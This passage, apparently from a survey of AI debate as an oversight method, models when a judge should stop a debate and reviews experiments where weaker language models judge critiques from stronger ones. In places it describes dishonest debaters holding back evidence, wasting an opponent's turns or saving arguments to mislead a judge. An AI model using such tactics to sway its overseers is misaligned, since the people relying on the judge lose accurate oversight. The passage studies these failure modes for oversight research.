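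When several messages are available, this one-step rule can make a judge stop much too early. The judge who starts from even odds with c = 0.02 stops after one message, when the probability of an error is 30% or 70%, because a second message alone cannot improve the verdict. The expected loss is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32, compared with 0.20 under the best policy. A judge who looks two messages ahead would continue, planning to hear a second critic and then a third if the first two disagree. They disagree 42% of the time, and the third critic then reduces the expected loss from a wrong verdict by 0.20. The average reduction is therefore 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.084, while the plan uses an average of 1.42 more messages, at a cost of about 0.028.

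At p = 0.1 with c = 0.01, even two messages are not far enough:

| Messages the judge looks ahead | Largest reduction in error | Expected reading cost | Read the first message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0134 | No |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.0147 | No |
| 4 | 0.0167 | 0.0153 | Yes |

The judge reads little because it stops as soon as one critic favours the program, so most plans end after a single message.

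*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains when a judge can rely on looking only a few messages ahead. If this turns up a plan that is better than stopping now, the judge is right to continue. If it doesn't, a longer plan might still be better than stopping. In practice, the judge can look one message ahead until that favors stopping, then two messages ahead, and so on.

Looking one step ahead is enough when the problem is monotone, meaning that once the next message is not worth its cost, no later message will be either, whatever the judge reads in the meantime. At p = 0.1, this condition fails if the debate can continue, because three declarations against the program would raise the probability of an error to 59%, where another message is worth 0.11. If the rules allow only two more messages, the condition holds and the judge can stop at once.

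Wang and colleagues' system for checking stored memories uses a limited look-ahead. It first looks for a single check worth its cost, and considers pairs only if it finds none. In their main test, this matched an exact planner on all the reported measures of safety, cost and success. Two steps can therefore be enough in practice, though the judge at p = 0.1 needs four. When the judge can choose among different noisy tests, always picking the one with the highest immediate value can also perform very poorly compared with the best plan, as Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) show in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*.

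### Stopping once the outcome is settled

A judge can sometimes end a debate early without losing accuracy and without having to decide how much time is worth. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, derived a rule for doing this when the evidence is independent. In their model, two debaters each reveal one true fact about the world per round, for a fixed number of rounds. The judge knows how strongly each fact bears on the question and adds up the log-odds. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest facts for its own side, and it doesn't matter who speaks first.

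Suppose that the calendar program is right and that the judge starts from even odds. The proposer has ten facts worth 3 decibans each, and the critic has two worth 6 each. All the evidence together favours the program by 18 decibans, which is a probability of 98%. In a short debate, however, the critic's few strong facts count for more:

| Rounds | Proposer's total | Critic's total | Probability that the program is right |
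|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 20% |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 33% |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 98% |

A judge who stops before the fourth round reaches the wrong verdict. At any point, the error in the judge's log-odds equals the difference between the evidence that each side has not yet presented. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is not Bayes-optimal because, as they acknowledge, it ignores that debaters select their evidence. A Bayes-optimal judge would know that a proposer with ten moderate facts looks weak at first.

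The early stop depends on both debaters presenting their strongest facts first. If the trailing debater's latest fact was worth s and m rounds remain, they can add at most m × s. The judge can stop when this is less than the lead. In a ten-round debate, the proposer trails by 6 decibans after the second round but could still add 8 × 3 = 24, so the judge can't stop yet. After the fifth round, the critic trails by 3 and has nothing left to add, so the judge can accept the program and skip the other five rounds.

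A debater who saves the best argument for last breaks the assumption, and the judge may then stop the debate too soon. The rule discourages this, since a debater who opens with weak arguments risks never getting to present the strong ones. The rule is meant only to reach the same result as the full debate, so if ten rounds are too few to bring out the important evidence, stopping early leads to the same mistake. Kovařík and Carey can also bound this error for a question that depends on at most K facts. After N rounds the debaters have revealed 2N facts, and each of the other K − 2N can move the log-odds by no more than the last revealed fact did.

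### Charging the judge for each round

Michael and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, deducting 0.05 from a judge's logarithmic score for each extra round. Without it, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether a judge can decide from limited evidence. They did not penalize the debaters, because a penalty might have led a debater who expected to lose to argue badly to end the debate sooner.

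A judge who follows a one-step rule, weighing this charge against the next round alone, can stop too early here as well, even though the average value of successive messages diminishes under logarithmic loss. Suppose that each round brought one message from the first table. A judge who starts from even odds and looks one round ahead would stop at a lead of three, with 93% confidence and an expected score of −0.70. The best policy is to wait for a lead of four and 97% confidence, which gives −0.67. Looking only one step ahead lowers the expected score much less than it did for verdicts, because every message now has some value.

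In the experiment, debates between humans lasted 2.7 rounds on average and gave the judge 0.09 bits per round. The average score was −0.89, slightly better than the −1 a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Consultancy with human experts lasted 4.0 rounds, gave 0.01 bits per round and scored −1.24. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate scored −1.20 and consultancy −1.16. Judges in the three conditions that scored below −1 were right 74% to 80% of the time, but they would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes and each extra round lowered their score by 0.05.

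Some judges also seem to have stopped too soon. In about a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict (about six), the judge stopped after a single round. In another 8% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, before either debater could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations, or rewarding correctness more. The figures don't include how often judges who stopped equally early were right, so we can't use them to estimate how many mistakes an extra round would prevent.

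Overconfidence is a likely cause of early stopping. Judges who gave an answer at least a 95% chance were right only 88% of the time. With messages like ours and a charge of 0.05, a judge should stop if their answer has a 97% chance of being right, but continue if it has an 88% chance. A judge who believes the chance is 97% when it is really 88% will therefore end the debate too early. A lower charge may not help, because the judge will still expect to gain almost nothing from the next round.

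## Rounds that overlap or depend on one another

So far, each critic has made its mistakes independently, so every message has added new evidence. In a real debate, a later message may only restate an earlier one, which makes it worth less than the independent model predicts. It may also respond to an earlier one, and the two can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

### Repeating the same evidence

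Suppose someone has run one test on the calendar program. The test fails for 80% of wrong programs and 20% of right ones. The debaters have read the test log but know nothing else about the program, and the judge has not seen the log. However many messages the debaters write, the judge can learn at most whether the test failed. With p = 0.3, a judge who read the log directly would be wrong 20% of the time, so no debate can bring the error below that.

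This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the truth about the program, X the debaters' evidence and M everything they write. If the truth affects the messages only through the evidence, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the mutual information. In words, summarizing, rephrasing or arguing about evidence cannot add information about the truth. A similar inequality holds for verdicts:

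lowest error after reading M ≥ lowest error after seeing X

The second inequality holds because a judge who has the evidence could simulate the debate alone, following the debaters' rules and tossing coins wherever they choose at random, and then give the verdict that a real debate would have led to. Seeing the evidence therefore can't be worse than reading the debate. This needs a separate proof because a message that carries more bits does not always prevent more mistakes.

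A judge who overlooks the repetition becomes overconfident. If three debaters each report the failed test and the judge treats the reports as independent, the judge will calculate the odds of an error as 3/7 × 4³, or about 27 to 1. The correct odds are still 12 to 7, a probability of 63%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a version of the inequality for debates. If the debaters' private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what the shared evidence does, a transcript of any length gives a Bayes-optimal reader who has the shared evidence no further information about the answer. Readers with limited time or ability can still benefit, because the debaters do some of the reasoning for them. The judge of the calendar program is such a reader, so X should stand for what the debaters have found out about the program rather than its text.

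Later rounds between copies of one model seem repetitive. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, decide whether a text supported a claim. They answered separately, read one another's arguments and answered again. Ji used a language model's numerical representation of meaning to measure how far each second-round argument was from the first-round arguments. The median distance was 0.068, where zero means no difference. An argument that differs only slightly could still be useful, since a short correction can matter.

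Rewriting the instructions did not remove most of the panel's mistakes. Of 120 test claims, the panel got 49 wrong under the original instructions and under all seven alternatives. The best alternative corrected seven claims, all of which the panel had previously declined to judge. Ji concludes that the agents changed how readily they committed to an answer, but did not find new evidence.

### Blind spots that every critic shares

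Critics can share a weakness even when they don't share a log. Suppose that p = 0.1 and that 30% of the errors are invisible to every critic of one kind, meaning that the critics respond to these programs exactly as they respond to right ones. Then 3% of all programs have invisible errors and 90% are right. If a transcript arises with probability g when the program is right, it also arises with probability g when the error is invisible. Accepting the program on that transcript adds at least 0.03g to the judge's overall error, and rejecting it adds at least 0.90g, so either verdict adds at least 0.03g. Since the g's of all possible transcripts add up to 1, the overall error cannot fall below 0.03, however many rounds follow.

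Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula for how the error approaches this floor. Let c be the share of errors that no critic of this kind can see, and s the probability that a critic catches an error that it can see. If the critics never object to right answers and their other misses are independent, the error after m critics is

p[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m]

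The floor is pc, here 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The table uses s = 0.5, so each critic catches 35% of all errors. The last column shows what a developer would predict from that 35% by assuming all misses are independent.

| Critics | Error with the shared blind spot | Error if all misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
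| 10 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

Testing a single critic could not reveal the blind spot, because the two columns start at the same value. With ten critics, the developer would expect one wrong verdict in 1,000 but get thirty. Gutiérrez recommends lowering c with new sources of evidence, tools, human expertise, independently trained models or formal checks.

A different kind of critic helps only as far as its blind spots differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they miss shares a and b of the false claims and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share of

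ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two kinds of critic each miss 30% of errors, the share of errors missed by both is 9% when ρ = 0 and 30% when ρ = 1. At p = 0.1, the floor is therefore between 0.009 and 0.03.

Choosing critics from different developers may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps explain these results. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of errors that our two critics both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%, but this benefit disappears if the critic from the other family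 misses 36% of errors instead of 30%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

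Correlation also limits how much a developer can gain from a larger panel. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, formed all ten possible three-member panels from their five best small models, which checked solutions against a reference answer. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. From their formula for the variance of a panel's errors, K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

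K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models, acting as judges, carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. The formula gives two votes for nine judges when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. More debaters may still help more than more rounds, as *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) generally found, because a new debater at least has a chance of knowing something new.

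### What a second model knows

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives the benefit of a second model from how much its knowledge differs from the first model's. Young represents each possible output as a vector and scores it by how far it extends in one ideal direction. Each model can produce outputs only in its own part of the space. Let K be the best score that the better of the two models can reach alone. Let η be the length of the part of the ideal direction that this model cannot represent but the two models can represent together. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the best combined score is √(K² + η²), and

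gain from the second model = √(K² + η²) − K

The ideal direction has length 1, so no score can exceed 1.

| K | η | Combined score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.806 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.207 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.806 | 0.706 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.806 |

When η is small compared with K, the gain is roughly η²/2K, so doubling η from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples it. Young concludes that a debate between similar models is unlikely to justify its overhead. When η is much larger than K, the gain is nearly η, and raising η by 0.1 raises the gain by almost 0.1.

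The large gains in the last two rows require unusual circumstances. Since K is the higher of the two models' scores, the second model also scores at most 0.1 alone, and nearly all the gain comes from combining what the two know. If their knowledge is entirely separate, η is the second model's own score, which cannot exceed K, so the gain is at most (√2 − 1)K, or 41% of K. The same limit applies in the symmetric case behind Young's remark that the gain grows without bound as the models become complementary, because η only rises to K in that case.

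The formula extends to more debaters. If the models so far have a combined score of S, another one adds √(S² + η²) − S, where η now measures what only the newcomer adds. Suppose that each new model has a cost of c, in the same units as the score. For small η, the developer should stop once

S ≥ η²/2c

For example, suppose the first model scores 0.5, each further model brings η = 0.2, and c = 0.03. The threshold is then 0.667. The second model adds 0.039 and the sixth adds 0.0305, which brings the score to 0.671. A seventh would add only 0.029, so the developer should stop at six.

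The rule is safe here because each model adds less than the one before. Young states that gains always shrink this way if the developer adds the most useful model first, but they can grow when two models are useful only together. Suppose that the first model scores 0.3 and that two others would each bring η = 0.1 alone but η = √0.82, about 0.91, together. Adding one of the two raises the score by 0.016, and then adding the other raises it by 0.638. A developer who applied the rule with c = 0.03 would never add either, because the first gain is smaller than c.

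Young also bounds the number of useful rounds. If the second model reveals one new direction per round and the first absorbs it, the exchange takes at most m rounds, where m is the number of directions in which their knowledge differs. If a debater holds back and reveals only a fraction γ of what it could each round, the number of rounds grows roughly as m/γ. Young therefore expects short debates to suffice for variants of one base model and longer ones to be worthwhile for models with different original training data. The bound is loose, however. The ideal is a single direction, so a helpful debater who could choose any direction could convey all of η in one round. The bound is more realistic if each round can convey only one item from a fixed list of facts.

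Young's result is about the best output the models could produce together, and it can't be converted into a judge's error. It assumes a judge who scores every output perfectly, but the main reason for holding a debate is that the judge can't. For two copies of one model, η = 0 and the gain is zero, yet a copy of the proposer can still show the judge an input on which the calendar program fails. In Irving and colleagues' pixel game, both agents saw the whole image, and the pixels they chose still helped the judge.

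The result also assumes the debate pools everything the two models know. Young shows how competition can prevent this. Suppose the debaters score 1.0 if both share what they know and 0.7 if both hold back. If each also receives a bonus above 0.3 for arguing for its own side, both hold back. Pooling may fail even without such a conflict. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-choice task among copies of one model, their debates scored below chance.

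### An objection that needs a rebuttal

Some messages have value only because of the reply they draw. With p = 0.1, a critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 is worthless alone, since an objection raises the probability of an error only to 31%. Suppose the proposer then replies to each objection, and the rebuttal succeeds for 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones. A rebuttal succeeds if it contains something the judge can recognize, such as a supporting line in the specification.

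Of 1,000 programs, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The critic objects to 80 of the wrong ones and 180 of the right ones. The rebuttal succeeds for 0.2 × 80 = 16 of the wrong programs and 0.9 × 180 = 162 of the right ones. The table compares this critic with a more careful one with f = 0.01 and the same catch rate.

| | Wrong programs, either critic | Right programs, f = 0.2 | Verdict, f = 0.2 | Right programs, f = 0.01 | Verdict, f = 0.01 |
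|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 20 | 720 | Accept | 891 | Accept |
| Objection, rebuttal succeeds | 16 | 162 | Accept | 8.1 | Reject |
| Objection, rebuttal fails | 64 | 18 | Reject | 0.9 | Reject |

With f = 0.2, the judge rejects only after a failed rebuttal. The judge wrongly accepts 36 programs (20 + 16) and wrongly rejects 18, for a total of 54 errors, so the error rate falls from 0.10 to 0.054. Neither message could reduce the error alone, because the objection by itself does not change the verdict and the rebuttal needs an objection to answer.

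With f = 0.01, the critique alone reduces the judge's error rate to 0.029, with 20 missed errors and 9 false alarms per 1,000 programs. Adding a rebuttal doesn't change this rate. Even after a successful rebuttal, the program is still twice as likely to be wrong as right, so the judge rejects every program that draws an objection.

A failed rebuttal multiplies the odds of an error by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a successful one multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. The rebuttal can therefore change the verdict only if the odds after the objection are between 1/8 and 9/2, or a probability of error between 11% and 82%. The probability is 31% after an objection from the first critic, which is inside this range, and 90% after one from the second, which is outside it. With p = 0.1 and t = 0.8, the rebuttal has value when f is between about 0.02 and 0.71. Its value is highest, at 0.056, when f is about 0.09,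 because an objection then raises the probability of error to 50% and leaves the judge undecided.

A judge who looks only one message ahead would never reach the rebuttal, so the critique and the rebuttal have to be valued as a pair. A third message adds much less. If a second, independent critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 reviews the program after the rebuttal, the number of wrong verdicts falls only from 54 to 52.4. The judge changes the verdict only when the rebuttal has failed and the second critic does not object.

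The calculation requires rebuttal success rates measured on programs that drew an objection. These may be worse than the rates for all programs, because a right program that attracts a false alarm is perhaps unusually confusing and so harder to defend. If the rebuttal succeeded for only 60% of these right programs, a failed rebuttal would double the odds of an error instead of multiplying them by eight. An objection from the first critic followed by a failed rebuttal would then leave the program slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the exchange would be worthless.

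### How many rounds are enough

Sometimes the evidence is useful only when it is complete. Suppose the calendar program has three steps, each of which either swaps a booking's start and end times or leaves them alone, with equal probability. The program is right if the number of swaps is even. A judge who knows what two of the steps do still has a 50% chance of error, because the third step determines whether the number is even. Learning about the steps one at a time therefore reduces the error probability by 0, 0 and 0.5.

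Kovařík and Carey use this kind of question to find how long a debate must be. They prove that N rounds of a feature debate, in which each debater reveals one fact per round, are enough if the answer depends on at most N facts. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone, so the other cannot stop the judge from learning the answer. In three rounds, an honest proposer can describe all three steps.

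If the debate has one round fewer than there are relevant facts, the judge may learn nothing. With three relevant facts and two rounds, for example, the proposer can describe only two of them. A critic who is wrong uses both turns to reveal irrelevant facts, and the judge ends at 50%. A Bayes-optimal judge, unlike the one in this model, might well become suspicious of a critic who reveals only irrelevant facts.

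The judge's confidence is not a reliable sign that the debate has gone on long enough. Suppose instead that each step has only a 10% chance of swapping the times, but that all three steps in this program do swap them, so the program is wrong. The judge's probability that the program is right starts at 76%, then changes to 18%, 90% and finally 0% as the judge learns about each step. A judge who stopped after the second step would be 90% confident that the wrong program was right.

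In other questions, one side has more to prove. Suppose the program is right only if eleven separate parts all work, and each has a 10% chance of working. A proposer with ten rounds can demonstrate only ten of them. The judge then gives the eleventh part, and so the whole program, a 10% chance of being right. The judge therefore rejects the program even when all eleven parts work.

A debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix. When a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer falls sharply, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. This resembles a false alarm and its rebuttal. Each problem and its fix add two facts on which the answer depends. If the three-step program also had two possible problems, each with a fix, seven rounds would be enough.

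When later facts can cancel earlier ones, speaking last is an advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order and comparing the results. If the judge ends at 80% when one debater speaks last and at 40% when the other does, the debate's answer could be off by at least 20 percentage points, half the gap. But getting the same result in both orders is weak evidence that the answer is accurate. In the two-round debate about fair swaps, the judge ends at 50% in either order despite having learned nothing.

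### How much of the debate the judge must read

A debate can be long without taking much of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

Suppose the calendar program has 1,024 steps that may swap the times. In a feature debate, the proposer would need up to 1,024 rounds to reveal them all, and the judge would have to follow every one. Suppose the proposer instead records after each step whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. If the final entry is false, at least one entry does not follow from the one before it. The critic names one such entry, which takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits plus one bit each for the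 entry, the previous entry and whether the step swaps the times, for a total of 13 bits.

The same method, cross-examination, works for any computation that consists of s elementary logical operations. One debater writes out the result of every operation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge needs to read at most

log₂ s + 3 bits

For about a million operations, that is 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. No debate can do much better, since the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. The problems that debate can settle when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by allowing a limited amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question.

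According to the paper's conclusion, the judge needs to read about 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That figure is the lower limit, log₂ 1,000,000. If the computation takes a trillion operations, the method above requires the judge to read 43 bits, which is still very little.

The length of a debate is therefore different from the amount the judge reads, but the paper shows that if the judge reads at most ℓ bits, the debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. A developer who worries about the judge's time should weigh each round by how much of it the judge has to read. In the example with 1,024 steps, the proposer's entries take little of the judge's time because the critic's message directs the judge to the few that matter.

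This saving depends entirely on the critic finding the false entry. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find it. If the critic misses it, the judge has no reason to look there, and reading a few more entries at random would hardly help. The paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' abilities are limited.

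## What fixed judges have gained from critiques and rebuttals

The judges in the previous examples weigh every message correctly. Researchers have also tested real judges, mostly language models, with debaters who follow instructions and are not trained during the experiment. The results depend heavily on what the judge could have worked out alone.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the set-up of Michael and colleagues, in which the judge cannot read the story but the debaters can show verified quotations from it. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

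| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge gained 28 percentage points from debate. A language model that read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate gave the model judge about three-fifths of what it could have gained from reading the story.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) repeated this test on three sets of questions about texts hidden from the judge. Debate again beat both consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than without help. Every judge did best when it read the text itself, which fits the data-processing inequality.

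### Questions the judge can answer alone

The gains mostly disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions. On nine of the sets, GPT-4 was less accurate as a judge than when it answered alone with the best of several prompting methods. Claude 2, a weaker model, also gained nothing from GPT-4's arguments on questions such as those in MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

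Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern on mathematics, logic and science questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. Judging a debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than answering alone, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself less accurate. They suspect training had prepared these models to answer questions rather than judge debates.

The Bayesian model explains why the gains should shrink when the judge can see the whole problem, but it doesn't explain the losses. A judge who can't see the story starts near p = 0.5, where a message is worth most, while a judge who sees the whole problem has already sorted the answers by inspection, so the debate can only correct the remaining errors.

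### More rounds of the same debate

Khan and colleagues also let debates run for up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge hardly changed, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. The language models judged best after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three and found no significant difference.

Debaters' poor use of the evidence may be part of the reason. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. A decisive passage was often available, but this debater never quoted it, or spent later rounds repeating quotations it had already used. Such rounds add length without adding evidence, and they may also have favoured the wrong side, since the model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

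The human judges expected more from extra rounds. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Yet letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not raise their accuracy. This is surprising because judges can use questions to direct the debate towards whatever they are least sure about.

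### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques and rebuttals separately, on tasks where the judge could see both the problem and the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of that model acted as a critic who could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

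The judge worked in four formats:

- It saw the answer alone.
- In consultancy, it also read the proposer's defence.
- In the critique format, it saw the answer and the critic's opening message.
- In full debate, both sides made further speeches.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for two classes, right answers and wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the class that the judge identifies with the share of its verdicts for that class that are correct. The table shows how many points debate gained over consultancy and the critique gained over the answer alone. The last column shows how often the judge's correct verdicts rested on its own checking, first without a critique and then with one.

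| Debater / judge | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critique over answer alone | Judge checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 61% → 25% |

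The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but those in the last two are not. For those two pairings, the experiment could not reliably detect gains smaller than about three to five points.

In the three successful pairings, judges did better than under consultancy mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Wrongly accepted answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers, while wrongly rejected ones changed by less than three points. On the logic puzzles, reading the proposer's defence in consultancy led the judges to reject far fewer right answers than when they saw the answer alone, but to accept more wrong ones.

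Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. For n nodes the sum is at least 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a sum of 3. The program would not reject this input, although the smallest possible sum is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

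In one failure, the critic correctly noted that a program went wrong when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program treated zero as a special case. The code had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues base their two conditions for debate to help on such cases and the rates in the table: the critic must classify answers better than the judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims. They present this as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The checking rates also depend on another language model's classifications of the verdicts, 51 to 89 in each programming cell, which no person has yet checked.

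### Comparing the gains with the theory

The published error counts allow a more exact comparison. They give p, t and f for each pairing, and show how often the judge made each kind of mistake when it saw the answer alone. We can treat the judge's own opinion as one message and the critic's stance as another, and calculate the lowest error possible from combining them.

In the gpt-oss pairing, 324 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. Alone, the judge accepts 130 of the wrong answers and rejects 37 of the right ones, an error rate of 16.7%. The critic objects to 47% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. If the judge and critic make their mistakes independently, the judge should reject an answer whenever either of them doubts it. It would then accept about 69 wrong answers and reject about 65 right ones, which would lower its error rate to 13.5%.

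The table gives the same calculation for every pairing. The last four columns show the percentage of wrong verdicts.

| Debater / judge | p | t | f | Judge alone | Critic alone | Predicted for both | Measured with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 21.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 24.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
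| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 22.6 |

The prediction is within two percentage points of the measured error in every pairing except gpt-oss. Its rates come from the same questions, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that the critic's stance alone can account for most of the gain. The Opus judge did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because it also used the critic's arguments.

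In the first three pairings, the critic is so much more reliable than the judge that the judge would do best to always follow the critic. The error rates therefore can't show whether these judges checked the critic's claims or copied its verdicts. A later analysis by the same researchers suggests that they copied a good deal. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop may be because critics err on harder questions.

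The calculation also suggests that debate failed for different reasons in the other two pairings. With the smaller Qwen models, there was little to gain, because even a judge that combined both opinions perfectly would have removed fewer than three percentage points of error. The real judge removed 2.5. With gpt-oss, the critic was less accurate than the judge but could still have helped by catching errors the judge missed. But the judge checked far fewer answers itself, and its error rose slightly.

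How much the judge could have gained from the critiques is uncertain, because the gpt-oss critic and judge belong to the same model family and probably make some of the same mistakes. If their mistakes overlapped completely, a Bayes-optimal judge would have gained nothing, but it would have done no worse than before. The real judge's error rate rose from 16.7% to 18.0%, though an increase that small could be due to chance.

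A critic less accurate than the judge can still help if the judge knows when to act on its message. The critic needs to be more accurate only if the judge will simply adopt its opinion.

### The same critic with a better judge

A critic's value also depends on how good the judge already is. Elasky and colleagues kept the speeches from the larger Qwen pairing but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 under debate. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge already caught many of the errors that the critic had revealed to the weaker one.

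The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own test, which led the 35B judge to reject many right answers when it had no critic. A simpler prompt improved consultancy and cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. With both the better judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because that judge then often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

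A developer who measured only the original combination would therefore have overestimated the critic's value. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable figure for this pairing. They also gave the judge two independent consultants to test whether debate did better only because it used more computation. Having two consultants did not significantly improve the 35B judge's performance, and it lowered the 4B judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

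### Why rebuttals made so little difference

Full debate and the critique format gave statistically indistinguishable results in the three successful pairings, and the judge reached the same verdict under both formats on 94% to 99% of questions. Leaving out the later speeches roughly halved the number of tokens.

The critics' error rates help explain this, because a reply has little chance of changing the verdict when the objection is strong evidence of an error, as in the earlier example of a careful critic. When the Gemini critic objected, the answer was wrong 97% of the time, or 35 times out of 36. A rebuttal could then change the verdict only if a correct proposer was more than 35 times as likely to write it as an incorrect one. The ratio is about 12 for Opus and between 5 and 6 for the larger Qwen pairing.

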